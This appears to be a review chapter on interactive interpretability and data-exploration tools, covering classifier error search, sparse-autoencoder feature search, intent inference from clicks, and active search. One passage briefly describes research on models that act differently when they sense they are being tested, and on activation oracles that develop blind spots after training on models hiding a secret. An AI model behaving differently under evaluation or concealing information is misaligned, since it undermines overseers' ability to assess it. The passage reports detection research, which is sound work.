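In the first study, 16 people spent about 20 minutes looking for errors in a classifier for cooking websites. The classifier counted words from a few hand-made lists, and the researchers had deleted most of these lists so that it would miss whole topics. It was wrong about 25.5% of 3,691 unlabelled pages. Most of these were "feature blindness" errors, which remain even after the page joins the training data, because the classifier has no word list that covers the topic. ("Feature" here means a word list, not a direction in a network's activations.)

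Participants found an average of 41 errors. For 15 of the 16, errors made up a larger share of their chosen pages than of the first 50 pages from random, stratified random or uncertainty sampling. Of the pages chosen by uncertainty sampling, 47.8% were errors but only 8.7% were feature blindness errors. Uncertainty sampling can miss these errors because a classifier can be confidently wrong about a topic it can't detect.

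This comparison favours the participants, because the researchers asked them to pick pages that the classifier got wrong, while the sampling methods took pages without anyone reading them first. People who picked out errors from a random sample would also have had a high proportion of errors among their picks, but the study had no such group.

A fairer measure counted every page whose predicted class conflicted with the nearby anchors, whether or not the participant chose it. For 12 of the 16 participants, these pages contained errors more often than random pages did, but on average they included only 13% of all errors. When the researchers restored the deleted word lists and retrained the classifier, every participant's pages improved its accuracy more than the uncertainty sample did, but only three participants' pages improved it more than random sampling did.

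In the second study, 14 people each built two classifiers from scratch, one for messages about cars and one for messages about gun politics, with 20 minutes for each. They used AnchorViz for one topic and uncertainty sampling with keyword search for the other. The anchors were now word lists.

| Topic | Measure | Uncertainty sampling and search | AnchorViz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Labels | 36.3 | 25.3 |
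| Cars | Test accuracy | 79% | 79% |
| Guns | Labels | 48.3 | 27.0 |
| Guns | Test accuracy | 68% | 69% |

AnchorViz users reached about the same accuracy with fewer labels, but they didn't save time, because both groups worked for 20 minutes. The researchers didn't test the difference between the tools for significance because the sample was small. AnchorViz also showed only the 100 messages closest to the classifier's decision boundary, so the study compared two ways of working through uncertain items more than anchors with uncertainty sampling. Eight participants preferred AnchorViz, two preferred the other tool and four had no preference.

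### Asking a question

A question can specify a calculation as well as a topic. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that answers questions about classifiers for tables of data, using their inputs and predictions but not their internals.

A user might ask how a diabetes classifier's predictions for patients over 30 would change if their body mass index (BMI) rose by 10. A language model translates the question into operations that select patients over 30, add 10 to their BMI and run the classifier again. In the paper's example, the share of these patients predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%.

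The best translator produced exactly the right operations for 63.5% of test questions about credit, 66.4% about reoffending and 76.8% about diabetes. For questions that needed combinations of operations absent from its training data, its accuracy fell to 44.6%, 24.1% and 51.2%. The translator was a small model by current standards, and a newer one would probably do better.

The system allows only valid operations, so a mistranslated question can still produce a sensible-looking answer to a different question. To make this easier to notice, the system includes the conditions it used in each reply, such as "age greater than 30".

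Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a point-and-click dashboard. The participants were 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with no machine learning experience, and 13 machine learning professionals. Each participant answered five multiple-choice questions with each tool.

| Group | Measure | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers | Questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
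| Healthcare workers | Accuracy on those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Machine learning professionals | Questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Machine learning professionals | Accuracy on those answered | 62.5% | 100% |

The healthcare workers answered about 79% of the questions correctly with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard, counting unanswered questions as wrong. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard. Almost half of the dashboard errors came from two questions that required users to find the right tab, select a patient and rank the patient's data by importance. Seventy-three percent of the healthcare workers said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future, compared with 54% of the professionals. One professional said they would almost always rather look at the data themselves.

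These results are much stronger than ConceptViz's because they include a comparison and correct answers. But every question had a definite answer that both tools could provide, whereas an analyst exploring a network often doesn't know what to ask.

For model internals, the closest equivalent is an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Earlier work covered narrow topics, such as how a model represents its user, and *Activation Oracles* (2025) extends it to questions of any kind. The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. The analyst feeds an activation from that model into the oracle's first layer and types a question.

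In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers used an oracle to find out from a model's activations whether it was treating a situation as a test or as real use. They took activations from three depths and presented the two possible answers in both orders, in case the oracle was biased towards the second.

Unlike TalkToModel, an oracle doesn't translate the question into operations that the analyst can check, so the analyst might have no reason to doubt a wrong answer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that training an oracle on activations from models that were hiding a secret word could leave it with blind spots for particular concepts, when one would expect it to become better at reading them.

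### Choosing a prediction or an error

Analysts who study a classifier can search for features without describing a concept. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, which ranks features by how they relate to the classifier's predictions and errors. In the paper's example, the classifier sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. Its sparse autoencoder has 6,144 features, eight of which are active on each token.

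For each feature, SAEfarer builds a confusion matrix from the articles in which at least one token activates the feature. The analyst then picks a predicted class and a true class. If they pick "business" and "science and technology", SAEfarer ranks features by how often the articles that activate them are technology stories that the model classified as business. The analyst can also rank features by their overall error rate.

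Ranking features by error rate can put minor ones first. Suppose one feature is active in 20 articles and the model gets 8 of them wrong, while another is active in 2,000 and the model gets 300 wrong. The first ranks higher, with an error rate of 40% compared to 15%, but the second is involved in far more errors. SAEfarer's table also shows how often each feature is active, which helps analysts spot this.

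The ranking treats weak and strong activations alike and shows only correlation. A feature for company names might be active in many misclassified technology articles without causing the mistakes. One way to check would be to change the feature's activation, as in ConceptViz.

Five PhD students who study interpretability or explainability each spent 30 minutes exploring the news model. They gave SAEfarer an average usability score of 79 out of 100 ("good") and generally found the rankings helpful. But they wanted to read whole articles, because they often couldn't tell from a short snippet whether the model was wrong or the article was mislabeled. Three of the five also wanted to search for features by the tokens that activate them.

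### When the explanation is wrong

ConceptViz can find a feature only through its explanation. Suppose GPT-4o-mini had described the typo feature as "informal online messages" because the feature's strongest examples came from chat rooms. A search for "spelling mistakes" would probably miss it, since even the top 2,000 matches are less than 0.5% of the features. The plot of activations against the explanation could reveal the error, but only if the analyst had already opened the feature, perhaps after finding it by accident in a search for chat messages.

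Explanations that look correct can also cause a search to miss relevant features. The "mathematics" feature that does not activate on algebra is an example of what Kim and colleagues call feature absorption. A search for mathematics may return that feature and miss the one that activates on algebra.

One response is to search the activating examples themselves. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* describes a tool that takes the image patches that activate a neuron most strongly and uses a model trained on both images and text to turn each patch into a list of numbers. It then compares the average of these lists with the list for the analyst's query. Because this method doesn't use written explanations, a bad explanation can't cause the search to miss a neuron. But the average depends on the strongest examples, so it may miss a concept that appears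 only at weaker activations.

An unsuccessful search for a concept is weak evidence that a network lacks it. When SemanticLens found no neuron for the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford, its developers took this to mean that the network had not learned them. The network might instead represent the breeds through a combination of neurons, none of which matches either name well.

An analyst can also search without explanations, by marking where a concept occurs and having the tool look for features that are active there. *ESSI* (Baker, 2026) applies this to an image generator. An automatic tool outlines the object in each generated image. Each feature's score is its share of the total activation inside the outlines of one kind of object, minus its share inside the outlines of other kinds. A feature that accounts for 4% of the activation on birds and 0.5% on other objects scores 0.035.

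Baker then looks for the smallest group of top-ranked features that distinguishes patches inside the outlines from patches outside them with at least 95% of the full set's accuracy. The same idea should work for text. An analyst could mark the misspelled words in a few hundred emails and rank features by how much more active they are on those words than on correctly spelled ones.

The comparison with other material is important because features can be active together without sharing a meaning. ConceptViz lets users select tokens and find other features that fire on them. When a user selected names such as Superman and Batman, the results included a feature that responded to characters from entertainment franchises, including Harry Potter, but not to Hercules, and another that fired most strongly on a mixture of unrelated texts.

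### When the analyst has no words for the fault

All these searches require the analyst to know what to look for. A participant in the second AnchorViz study described this difficulty with keyword search: "I don't know what I'd wanna search for." If a classifier for oxen relies on palm trees in the background, a developer who doesn't suspect this won't search for "palm tree".

Searching by example helps only after someone has come across an example of something odd. In Visual Feature Search, the analyst can highlight a strange patch without naming it. In the first AnchorViz study, participants used example-based anchors to pull foreign-language pages out of the way without defining a language. The word-list anchors in the second study gave participants no good way to do this.

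Analysts can look for what they didn't expect by starting from the model's errors, as SAEfarer does, but this requires correct labels and won't reveal a model that gets the right answer for a bad reason. They can also list everything they expect and inspect whatever is left. Participants in the second AnchorViz study did this by using anchors to pull away documents on familiar topics, then opening those that stayed in the middle. But the dots there overlapped, so participants couldn't get through many of them.

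SemanticLens applies the same approach to neurons. Its developers listed concepts related to oxen, then picked out the neurons that mattered to the "ox" prediction but matched none of those concepts. Inspecting these neurons by hand, they found some for palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, all of which often appeared in the training photographs of oxen. They then generated images of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, with no ox. The network ranked "ox" among its top five predictions for more than half of these images.

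This is the most convincing of the replies, because it revealed a fault that nobody had to name in advance, and a separate test showed that the fault affected predictions. It works less well when many neurons match nothing on the list, as with an older network, VGG-16, because the analyst then has to read through all of them. It can also miss a neuron that responds to both horns and palm trees, if the neuron's average is close enough to "horns" for the tool to count it as expected.

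## When the tool infers intent from behaviour

A tool can guess what analysts are looking for from what they click, select and ignore, even when they can't describe it. Analysts then don't have to phrase a request, but a wrong guess is hard to notice when they haven't stated their aim. The main tests of such guesses used synthetic scatterplots, crime maps and company records, not model internals.

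### The question, the pattern and the action

Suppose an analyst drags a box around some dots on a map of emails, arranged by their activations in a spam filter. The analyst's domain question might be why the filter fails on short emails, and the pattern they want to select might be a cluster. In *Predicting Intent Behind Selections in Scatterplot Visualizations*, Gadhave, Görtler and colleagues (2021) try to infer the pattern from the selection.

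Single actions are easy to record but explain little. The scientist's domain question would explain the most, but a selection rarely reveals it. For example, some scientists select outliers to remove bad data, while others want to find out what makes those points unusual. Software can compute patterns such as outliers from the data alone, and a recorded pattern is easier to reuse than a list of selected items. The Visualization Design Lab's *Can We Guess Why you Selected Something in a Scatterplot?* points out that a history containing "filter outliers" is more informative than one containing "filter selection".

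Gadhave and colleagues interviewed six scientists from their university to find out which patterns matter. The scientists, who worked in fields such as nursing, astrophysics and surgery, marked interesting patterns on printed scatterplots of their own data.

| Pattern | Interviews that mentioned it | How the tool finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers | 6 | Looks for points in sparse areas |
| Correlations | 5 | Fits a line or curve and keeps the points close to it |
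| Categories | 4 | Groups points by a recorded category |
| Ranges | 4 | Finds a short list of cut-offs that separates the selected points from the rest |
| Clusters | 3 | Runs two clustering algorithms with various settings |
| Best trade-offs | 2 | Keeps points that no other point beats on both measures, such as hotels for which no other is both cheaper and closer to the centre |

The count for clusters is uncertain. Two people analysed the transcripts, and the code counts published by Gadhave and colleagues show that in every interview at least one of them found clusters, but both did in only two interviews. If people disagree about when someone is talking about a cluster, software will sometimes misjudge it too.

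### Matching a selection to a pattern

The tool makes its guess in four steps:

1. Run the algorithms on each pair of dimensions, with several settings. For example, one clustering algorithm divides the points into two groups, then three, and so on up to seven, which gives 27 candidate clusters for each pair.
2. Remove duplicate candidates and score the rest by how well they match the analyst's selection.
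3. Show the candidates in a ranked table, with the top three in a pop-up next to the selection.
4. If the analyst clicks a candidate, replace the selection with it. Hovering over a candidate first shows a preview.

The prototype repeated the first step after every interaction, which would be slow with a lot of data. But only the ranges depend on the selection, so a tool could compute the other candidates in advance.

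The three scores compare the set of selected points, S, with the set of points in a candidate pattern, C. The first is the Jaccard similarity (shared points divided by all points in either set), which suits a finished selection. The second is for completing a partial selection:

|S ∩ C| / (|S ∩ C| + |C \ S| + 0.2 |S \ C| + 3).

Here C \ S contains the pattern's points that the analyst hasn't selected, and S \ C contains selected points outside the pattern. The 3 prevents one or two matching points from giving a candidate a high score.

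The third score is a probability from a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each selected point as a separate piece of evidence for or against a candidate. The candidates' probabilities add up to 1.

Ranges need their own scoring rule, because a long enough list of cut-offs can match any selection perfectly. The tool arranges the cut-offs in a decision tree and gives a tree of depth d a score of 1/d², so a single cut-off scores 1 and a tree of depth two scores 0.25.

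### An ambiguous selection

The scores can rank candidates differently for the same selection. Suppose an analyst selects eight points on a plot of 200. One candidate is a cluster of 20 points that contains all eight, and another is a set of ten outliers that contains six of them. The two candidates can overlap because a small group far from the rest of the data may count as both a cluster and a set of outliers.

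| Score | Cluster | Outliers | Better match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | 0.40 | 0.50 | Outliers |
| Score for partial selections, as printed | 0.35 | 0.45 | Outliers |
| Probability, if these are the only candidates | 73% | 27% | Cluster |
| Share of the selection covered | 1.00 | 0.75 | Cluster |

The probabilities assume that both patterns were equally likely beforehand and that the classifier adds one to each point's count in each pattern, a standard way to avoid probabilities of zero. The two selected points outside the outlier set then greatly reduce its probability. The last row is a simpler measure that Gadhave and colleagues don't use. It ignores the size of the pattern, so a pattern that contained the whole data set would always score 1.

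The formula for partial selections fully penalises points in the pattern that the analyst hasn't selected yet, even though an unfinished selection should leave some out. It reduces the penalty for selected points outside the pattern instead. Applying the factor of 0.2 to the unselected points would give the cluster 0.60 and the outliers 0.51, reversing their ranking. The printed formula may contain a mistake, since Gadhave and colleagues say they wanted a score that doesn't penalise incomplete selections.

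The right answer depends on what the analyst is doing. An analyst who has nearly finished selecting the outliers and caught two extra points by accident would want the outliers, while one who has just started on the cluster would want the cluster. Further selections can help the tool choose between them. If the analyst adds two more points that belong only to the cluster, the cluster's Jaccard similarity rises to 0.50 and that of the outliers falls to 0.43. The tool could also show both candidates and let the analyst choose.

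### Whether suggestions improved selections

Gadhave and colleagues tested the suggestions on 128 people recruited online. The participants selected specified patterns in synthetic scatterplots of 200 to 222 points, both with and without suggestions. The interface hid the names of the suggested patterns, so participants had to judge them by the points they contained.

Five doctoral students had each marked by hand the points they judged correct. A point counted as correct if at least four of them marked it, and the researchers ignored points that two or three marked. Accuracy was the Jaccard similarity between a participant's selection and the correct points.

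In this first study, suggestions made outlier selections worse. The researchers traced the problem to their outlier algorithm, which compared each point with its immediate neighbours. They added another algorithm and repeated the outlier tasks with 130 participants. The table shows median accuracy and average time.

| Task | Accuracy without suggestions | Accuracy with suggestions | Seconds without | Seconds with |
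|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster | 0.878 | 0.919 | 21.5 | 27.4 |
| Linear correlation | 0.926 | 0.976 | 25.2 | 28.8 |
| Curved correlation | 0.924 | 0.954 | 28.4 | 32.8 |
| Best trade-offs | 0.705 | 0.794 | 27.7 | 33.2 |
| Outliers, first study | 0.807 | 0.722 | 23.8 | 33.0 |
| Outliers, second study | 0.670 | 0.735 | 25.7 | 37.5 |

Suggestions improved accuracy on every task except the first outlier test, but users took longer with them. They helped most when the pattern was hard to see. Accuracy on hard cluster tasks rose from 0.780 to 0.856, while on easy ones it was 0.967 with or without suggestions. The Visualization Design Lab argues that a few extra seconds matter little when someone is analysing important data. That is reasonable for a single selection, but less so for an analyst who makes hundreds.

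These figures probably overstate the benefit of adding suggestions to a tool, because they include only the trials in which participants used a suggestion (61% in the first study and 53% in the second). The researchers suspect that participants ignored suggestions in the other trials to save effort. But participants may also have ignored suggestions that looked wrong, and in those trials the suggestions could not have improved accuracy.

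Participants chose a suggestion of the right type about 70% of the time, with rates ranging from 99% for clusters to 34% for curved correlations, which they often confused with linear ones. These rates reflect both the software and the person, since participants picked from a list. A suggestion of the right type can still include the wrong points. In the second study, participants chose an outlier pattern 380 times, but only 178 of those selections had an accuracy above 0.75.

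Even the formal definition of a pattern may not match what people mean by it. On the trade-off task, many of the doctoral students left out points that belonged to the mathematically correct answer, so participants who accepted that answer scored only about 0.85.

Two further limits matter for exploring a network. The tool can't suggest a pattern its algorithms haven't found, and it always suggests something, because the ranking has no option for "no pattern". Participants were also told which pattern to select, so the study, like TalkToModel's, didn't test open-ended exploration.

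### From a rough gesture to a selection

Sketch-based brushing similarly infers the analyst's intent from a single gesture. The analyst clicks in the middle of a group of points and drags to its edge, and the software works out which points to select. Fan and Hauser (2021), in *On sketch-based selections from scatterplots using KDE*, report that this takes about 41% of the time needed to draw an outline around the points.

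Three methods were compared. The first fits an ellipse to the data around the click. The second estimates how densely the points are packed and selects the dense region nearest the click. The third is a neural network trained on other people's gestures and the points they meant to select.

| Method | Overlap with intended points, original study | Overlap, new people and data | Accuracy on rings (original study) | Accuracy on spirals (new data) |
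|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipse | 0.84 | 0.91 | 51% | 50% |
| Density | 0.81 | 0.90 | 53% | 54% |
| Neural network | 0.98 | 0.93 | 95% | 41% |

Overlap is again measured by Jaccard similarity. The neural network's large lead in the original study came partly from testing it on data that included its training examples. It remained slightly ahead on new data, but did worst on spirals, a shape absent from its training data. A tool that learns from past selections may therefore work well on familiar patterns but fail on the unusual structure an analyst hopes to find.

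### Predicting the next click

A series of clicks can reveal more about an analyst's intent than a single selection. *Follow the Clicks* (Ottley, Garnett and Wan, 2019) models the analyst's attention as a hidden position that shifts a little from one click to the next. Its coordinates represent visual features such as location and colour.

The software keeps many guesses about this position. After each click, it gives more weight to the guesses that fit it, then ranks the dots by how close they are to the heavily weighted guesses. It also estimates how much each feature matters. For example, several clicks on widely spaced red dots would suggest that colour matters more than location.

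The researchers tested the method on a map of 1,951 crimes in St. Louis, with each dot coloured by type of crime. Participants answered questions such as how many cases of arson happened after noon, or how many robberies took place in a shaded area. *A Unified Comparison of User Modeling Techniques for Predicting Data Interaction* (Ha, Monadjemi and colleagues, 2022) later had the method list the 100 dots most likely to be clicked next, before each click. For questions about a location, the list contained the next click 95% of the time, compared with about 5% for a random list.

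### Ranking explanations of a whole session

Monadjemi, Garnett and Ottley (2020), in *Competing Models*, start from the data's attributes instead of its appearance on the screen. Their method considers every combination of attributes that might explain the clicks. It starts by giving each explanation M the same probability and updates it after each click with Bayes' rule:

P(M | clicks) ∝ P(clicks | M) × P(M).

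An explanation becomes more probable if it makes the observed clicks more likely than other explanations do. In the paper's small example, a user explores seven restaurants, each with a location and a type of food. The user clicks a Persian restaurant and then a nearby Mexican one.

| What explains the clicks | At the start | After one click | After two clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither attribute | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
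| Location only | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Food only | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.70 |

Adding the rows that involve location gives a probability of 0.80 that location matters. The same sum for food gives 0.86. The method predicts the next click by averaging the predictions of all four explanations, weighted by their probabilities, which makes another Mexican restaurant the most likely choice.

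These probabilities look too extreme for the evidence. One click can't show whether the location or the food attracted the user, and the second restaurant serves a different cuisine from the first. The example explains the calculation well, but it also shows why users shouldn't take such numbers at face value.

The results on the crime map were better. After 12 clicks, the method identified the relevant attributes significantly more strongly than an earlier statistical test did, for questions about location and for questions about location and type together. It also usually predicted the next click better than Ottley's method, and otherwise did about as well.

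The earlier test did slightly better on questions about the type of crime. Those questions concerned homicide and arson, which are rare in the data, and the test compares a user's clicks with the overall mix of crimes. The Bayesian method, as Monadjemi and colleagues set it up, does not account for that mix. Five clicks on arson should count as stronger evidence of interest than five clicks on a common crime. Analysts of neural networks are often looking for rare cases, so a tool for them should account for how common each type of case is in the data.

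The method would also need adapting. With d attributes there are 2^d explanations, which is 128 for seven attributes but far too many to handle if each neuron in a 512-neuron layer is an attribute. A tool could instead describe each input by a few attributes, such as its source, length, correct label and predicted label. Ten of these would give only 1,024 explanations.

### Set tasks and open exploration

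Click prediction works much worse when people explore freely. Ha and colleagues compared six ways of predicting the next interaction, one of which averaged the other five. The table shows the best result for each task when the software could list 100 items.

| Data | Task | Best success rate | Random list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,951 crimes | Questions about a location | 95% | 5% |
| 1,951 crimes | Questions about a type of crime | 93% | 5% |
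| 1,951 crimes | Questions about both | 98% | 5% |
| 3,000 social media posts | Find posts about illness | Below 50% | 3% |
| 500 companies | Explore freely | 51% | 20% |

The crime questions were especially favourable for prediction, because they specified which dots to click. Once someone has clicked several cases of arson, the software only has to list the other arson cases. Compared with chance, prediction was much weaker for companies than for posts. The success rates were similar, but a list of 100 covers a fifth of the companies and only a thirtieth of the posts.

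No method did best on every task. The average of the methods did best on two of the three kinds of crime question, while Ottley's method did best on the third, location, and on the companies. A list of 100 items is a lot for an analyst to read, but a shorter list can only lower the success rate.

Intent is hard to infer from free exploration partly because much of the recorded behaviour means nothing. People who explored the company data hovered over an average of 391 dots per session, often only because the pointer passed over one dot on its way to another. Monadjemi and colleagues kept only hovers longer than one second, which reduced the average to about 27.

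In *Intelligent Drill-Down* (2026), a language model uses a log of the user's interactions to infer what the user wants, and the user decides whether the system records those interactions. This can keep irrelevant clicks out of the log, but users have to know in advance which actions are worth recording, and during free exploration they may find out only afterwards.

Even a correct inference about attributes can miss much of what interests an analyst. Monadjemi and colleagues examined one session in which a user explored the crime map freely. After eight clicks, their method gave a probability of more than 95% that location alone explained the clicks. The user later reported that two cars had been stolen from the same block in the same week, a finding that depended on the type of crime and the date as well as the location. The researchers suggest that the user was comparing different types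 of crime before settling on this finding.

A correct prediction isn't necessarily a useful suggestion. These tests count a prediction as correct if the person went on to click that item without help, but an analyst might benefit more from being shown an item they would have missed.

The tool can help with this by using the same inference to show analysts what they have neglected. Monadjemi and colleagues distinguish intentional bias, such as looking only at the neighbourhood the question is about, from unintentional bias. The tool can't distinguish the two from clicks alone, but analysts can once it shows them the imbalance. Monadjemi and colleagues cite an experiment by Sarvghad, Tory and Mahyar in which people who could see which attributes they had already covered asked more questions and explored more broadly, without losing depth.

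### When to act on a guess

A tool that has guessed an analyst's intent still has to decide whether to do anything about it. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, treats this as a choice under uncertainty. Let p be the probability that the guess is right. Acting on a right guess brings a net benefit b compared with doing nothing, and acting on a wrong one brings a net cost c. Acting is worthwhile when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

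p × b > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (c + b).

If b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/4, so the tool should act whenever its guess has more than a 25% chance of being right. Just above that threshold, most of its guesses would be wrong, but the benefit from the right ones would make up for them.

The harm from a wrong guess depends on the action. Adding a few suggested emails to the edge of the screen does little harm, but hiding emails the tool considers irrelevant could do much more, because the analyst might never discover the mistake. If hiding them has a benefit of 1 when the guess is right and a harm of 9 when it is wrong, the threshold for acting rises to 90%.

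Horvitz applied these ideas in LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. A classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability that the user wanted to open the calendar. The penalty assigned to an unwanted interruption could be higher when the user was concentrating on something else. LookOut also waited longer before offering help with long messages, because Horvitz had observed that people wanted more time to read them.

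The tool can also ask before acting, which helps less than acting at once if the guess is right but does much less harm if it is wrong. Suppose acting at once has b = 3 and c = 1, while asking first gains 2 if the guess is right and loses 0.2 if it is wrong. The best choice is then to do nothing when the probability that the guess is right is below about 9%, ask when it is between 9% and 44%, and act when it is above 44%.

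Gadhave and colleagues designed a pop-up that leaves the selection unchanged until the analyst accepts a suggestion. Even asking for approval this way seems to slow analysts down, since trials with suggestions took roughly 4 to 12 seconds longer.

Horvitz's rule works only if p is a realistic probability, and the scores for matching patterns don't provide one. A Jaccard similarity of 0.50 doesn't mean that the guess has a 50% chance of being right. Naive Bayes does give probabilities, but they add up to 1 over the candidates even if the analyst selected the points for some other reason. In the ambiguous example, naive Bayes gave the cluster a probability of 73%, well above the 25% threshold. If there were a 70% chance that the analyst had neither pattern in mind, the cluster's probability would fall to about 22%, and the tool should leave the selection alone.

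Developers could estimate p more reliably by recording how often analysts accept suggestions with a given score. But a high acceptance rate could also mean that analysts trust the tool too readily, so developers would need to check some accepted suggestions against what the analysts say they wanted.

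## Choosing what to show next

After an analyst marks some items as relevant or irrelevant, a tool can train a classifier on these labels. A selection rule then uses the classifier's predictions to choose which items to show next. The best rule depends on the goal, because the rule that finds relevant items fastest is not the best one for training a classifier, and neither is designed to find every kind of relevant item.

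### Three rules and five snippets

Suppose an analyst has noticed that the typo unit also fires on some correctly spelled names and wants to find more of these cases. The analyst has labelled a few dozen snippets as relevant or irrelevant. The tool represents each snippet by the model's activations, and estimates the probability that an unlabelled snippet x is relevant from the labels of its nearest neighbours:

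p(x) = (γ + r) / (1 + n).

Here n is the number of labelled neighbours, r is how many of those are relevant, and γ is a starting guess, set to 0.1 in this example. *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (Nguyen and Garnett, 2022) uses this classifier partly because it updates quickly after each label.

| Snippet | Labelled neighbours | Relevant neighbours | Probability of relevance | Chosen by |
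|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 0.91 | Greedy active search |
| B | 4 | 3 | 0.62 | |
| C | 3 | 2 | 0.53 | Uncertainty sampling |
| D | 4 | 1 | 0.22 | |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | |

Random choice ignores the probabilities and gives each snippet a 20% chance.

Uncertainty sampling picks the item whose most likely label has the lowest probability:

x* = argmin over x of [max over y of P(y|x)].

The rule picks C, because its most likely label, "relevant", has a probability of only 0.53, while E's most likely label, "irrelevant", has a probability of 0.90. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) calls this version of the rule "least confidence" and lists two others, one based on the margin between the top two labels and one based on entropy. All three pick the same item when there are only two labels, but they can disagree when there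 are three. For example, least confidence prefers an item with probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 to one with 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04, while the margin rule prefers the second.

Active search aims to find as many relevant items as possible within a fixed number of checks. Its greedy version always picks the item most likely to be relevant:

x* = argmax over x of P(relevant|x).

That is A. If A is a neighbour of B and the analyst confirms that A is relevant, B's probability rises from 0.62 to 0.68. If A is irrelevant, B's probability falls to 0.52, and uncertainty sampling may choose B next.

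The tool has the least information about E, which has no labelled neighbours, but only random choice could select it. Uncertainty sampling selects items with conflicting evidence. When relevant items are rare, a snippet unlike anything the analyst has seen gets a low probability of relevance by default, so uncertainty sampling skips it as if it were known to be irrelevant.

### Why the greedy rule can fall short

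The greedy rule looks only one check ahead. *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (2012) proves that it can perform arbitrarily worse than a rule that looks even slightly further ahead.

For example, an analyst might have time to check ten snippets. Many of the candidates are unrelated to each other, and each has a 40% chance of being relevant. Another ten are nearly identical, with a 30% chance that all are relevant and a 70% chance that none are. The greedy rule never tries the near-identical snippets and finds four relevant snippets on average. Checking one of them first raises the average to about 5.5. If it is relevant, the analyst can check the other nine, and if not, nine checks remain for the unrelated snippets.

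The best possible plan is far too slow to compute for a large data set, so practical methods approximate it. Nguyen and Garnett's method, for instance, assumes that all the checks remaining after the next item will be made in one batch.

### A simulated search through messages

*Guided Data Discovery in Interactive Visualizations via Active Search* (Monadjemi, Chai and colleagues, 2020, revised 2022) compared the three rules on invented social media messages about an epidemic in a fictional city. Of the 50,000 messages, 1.3% (about 650) mentioned illness. The researchers ran each rule 100 times, starting each search from one relevant message and checking 250 more.

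| Rule | Relevant messages found | Distinct symptoms found | Classifier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.62 |
| Uncertainty sampling | 63.8 | 17.8 | 0.84 |
| Greedy active search | 196.2 | 19.8 | 0.82 |

The classifier score is the chance that the trained classifier ranks a random relevant message above a random irrelevant one, so guessing would score 0.5. Uncertainty sampling produced a slightly better classifier, but active search found three times as many relevant messages. Active search is therefore the better choice for an analyst who wants examples to read. The small difference in scores is some reason to prefer uncertainty sampling when the goal is a classifier that can label the rest of the data.

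Active search found the most symptoms, but only two more than uncertainty sampling, and the margins of error overlap. It found about one new symptom for every ten relevant messages, compared with one for every 3.6 under uncertainty sampling. Most of the extra relevant messages it found repeated symptoms it had already found.

### When people did the searching

The simulation used perfect labels and involved no human readers. Monadjemi and colleagues also ran a pre-registered study in which people searched messages on a map of the same city. They recruited 130 people online and kept 123 after removing those who, for example, had technical problems or barely used the map. Participants had up to ten minutes to bookmark messages about illness. For 49 of them, the tool highlighted ten suggestions from active search and updated these after every bookmark. The other 74 searched without suggestions.

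The data set was smaller and easier than the one in the simulation, with 3,000 messages, a third of them relevant. Even perfect suggestions could therefore contain only three times as many relevant messages as random ones.

| Average per person | Without suggestions (74 people) | With suggestions (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant messages bookmarked | 53.9 | 73.4 |
| Messages inspected per minute | 16.7 | 14.3 |
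| Share of inspected messages that were relevant | 39% | 63% |
| Distinct symptoms found | 16.1 | 15.6 |

Guided participants inspected fewer messages but bookmarked about 36% more that were relevant. They found slightly fewer distinct symptoms, but that difference could easily be chance.

The table includes only 40 of the 49 guided participants because the researchers left out nine who never bookmarked a suggestion. This weakens the comparison because random assignment should give both groups a similar share of people who would ignore suggestions, but the researchers could identify and remove them only in the guided group. The guided participants who remained may have been more attentive or cooperative to begin with than the other group. The result is also closer to the effect of using suggestions than to the effect of adding them to a tool, since some users will ignore them. The nine had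 no obvious reason to ignore the suggestions, since 82% of the messages suggested to them were relevant.

But the exclusion can't account for the whole difference. If the nine had each bookmarked 54 relevant messages, like the average unguided person, the guided average would fall from 73 to about 70. If they had bookmarked none, the average would still be about 60. The researchers also report that the exclusion does not change their conclusions.

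A larger study from the same group, *Guided By AI* (Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley, 2024), avoids the problem by keeping guided participants whether or not they used the suggestions. It analysed 392 people doing a similar task. Guidance again increased the number of relevant messages people found, and this time it also slightly increased the number of distinct symptoms, from a median of 14 to 16. People who used more suggestions tended to find more symptoms, though the correlation was weak.

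Ha and colleagues also varied how common relevant messages were. When only 9% were relevant, instead of 36%, participants used suggestions more often even though fewer of the suggestions were correct. They still rarely accepted irrelevant suggestions, which made up about 3% of those they accepted in the harder task and about 1.5% in the easier one. Showing the tool's confidence or the most influential word next to each suggestion did not measurably change how often participants used them.

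### More finds without more kinds

Favouring items like those already found relevant raises yield, the number of relevant items found, but does not necessarily widen coverage, the range of different kinds among them. If the analyst's first finds for the typo unit are surnames, the greedy rule will favour snippets that resemble surnames. Brand names that also activate the unit may lie elsewhere among the activations, and the tool is unlikely to show them while it can still find surnames. The search will seem to the analyst to be going very well, because nearly every suggestion is relevant.

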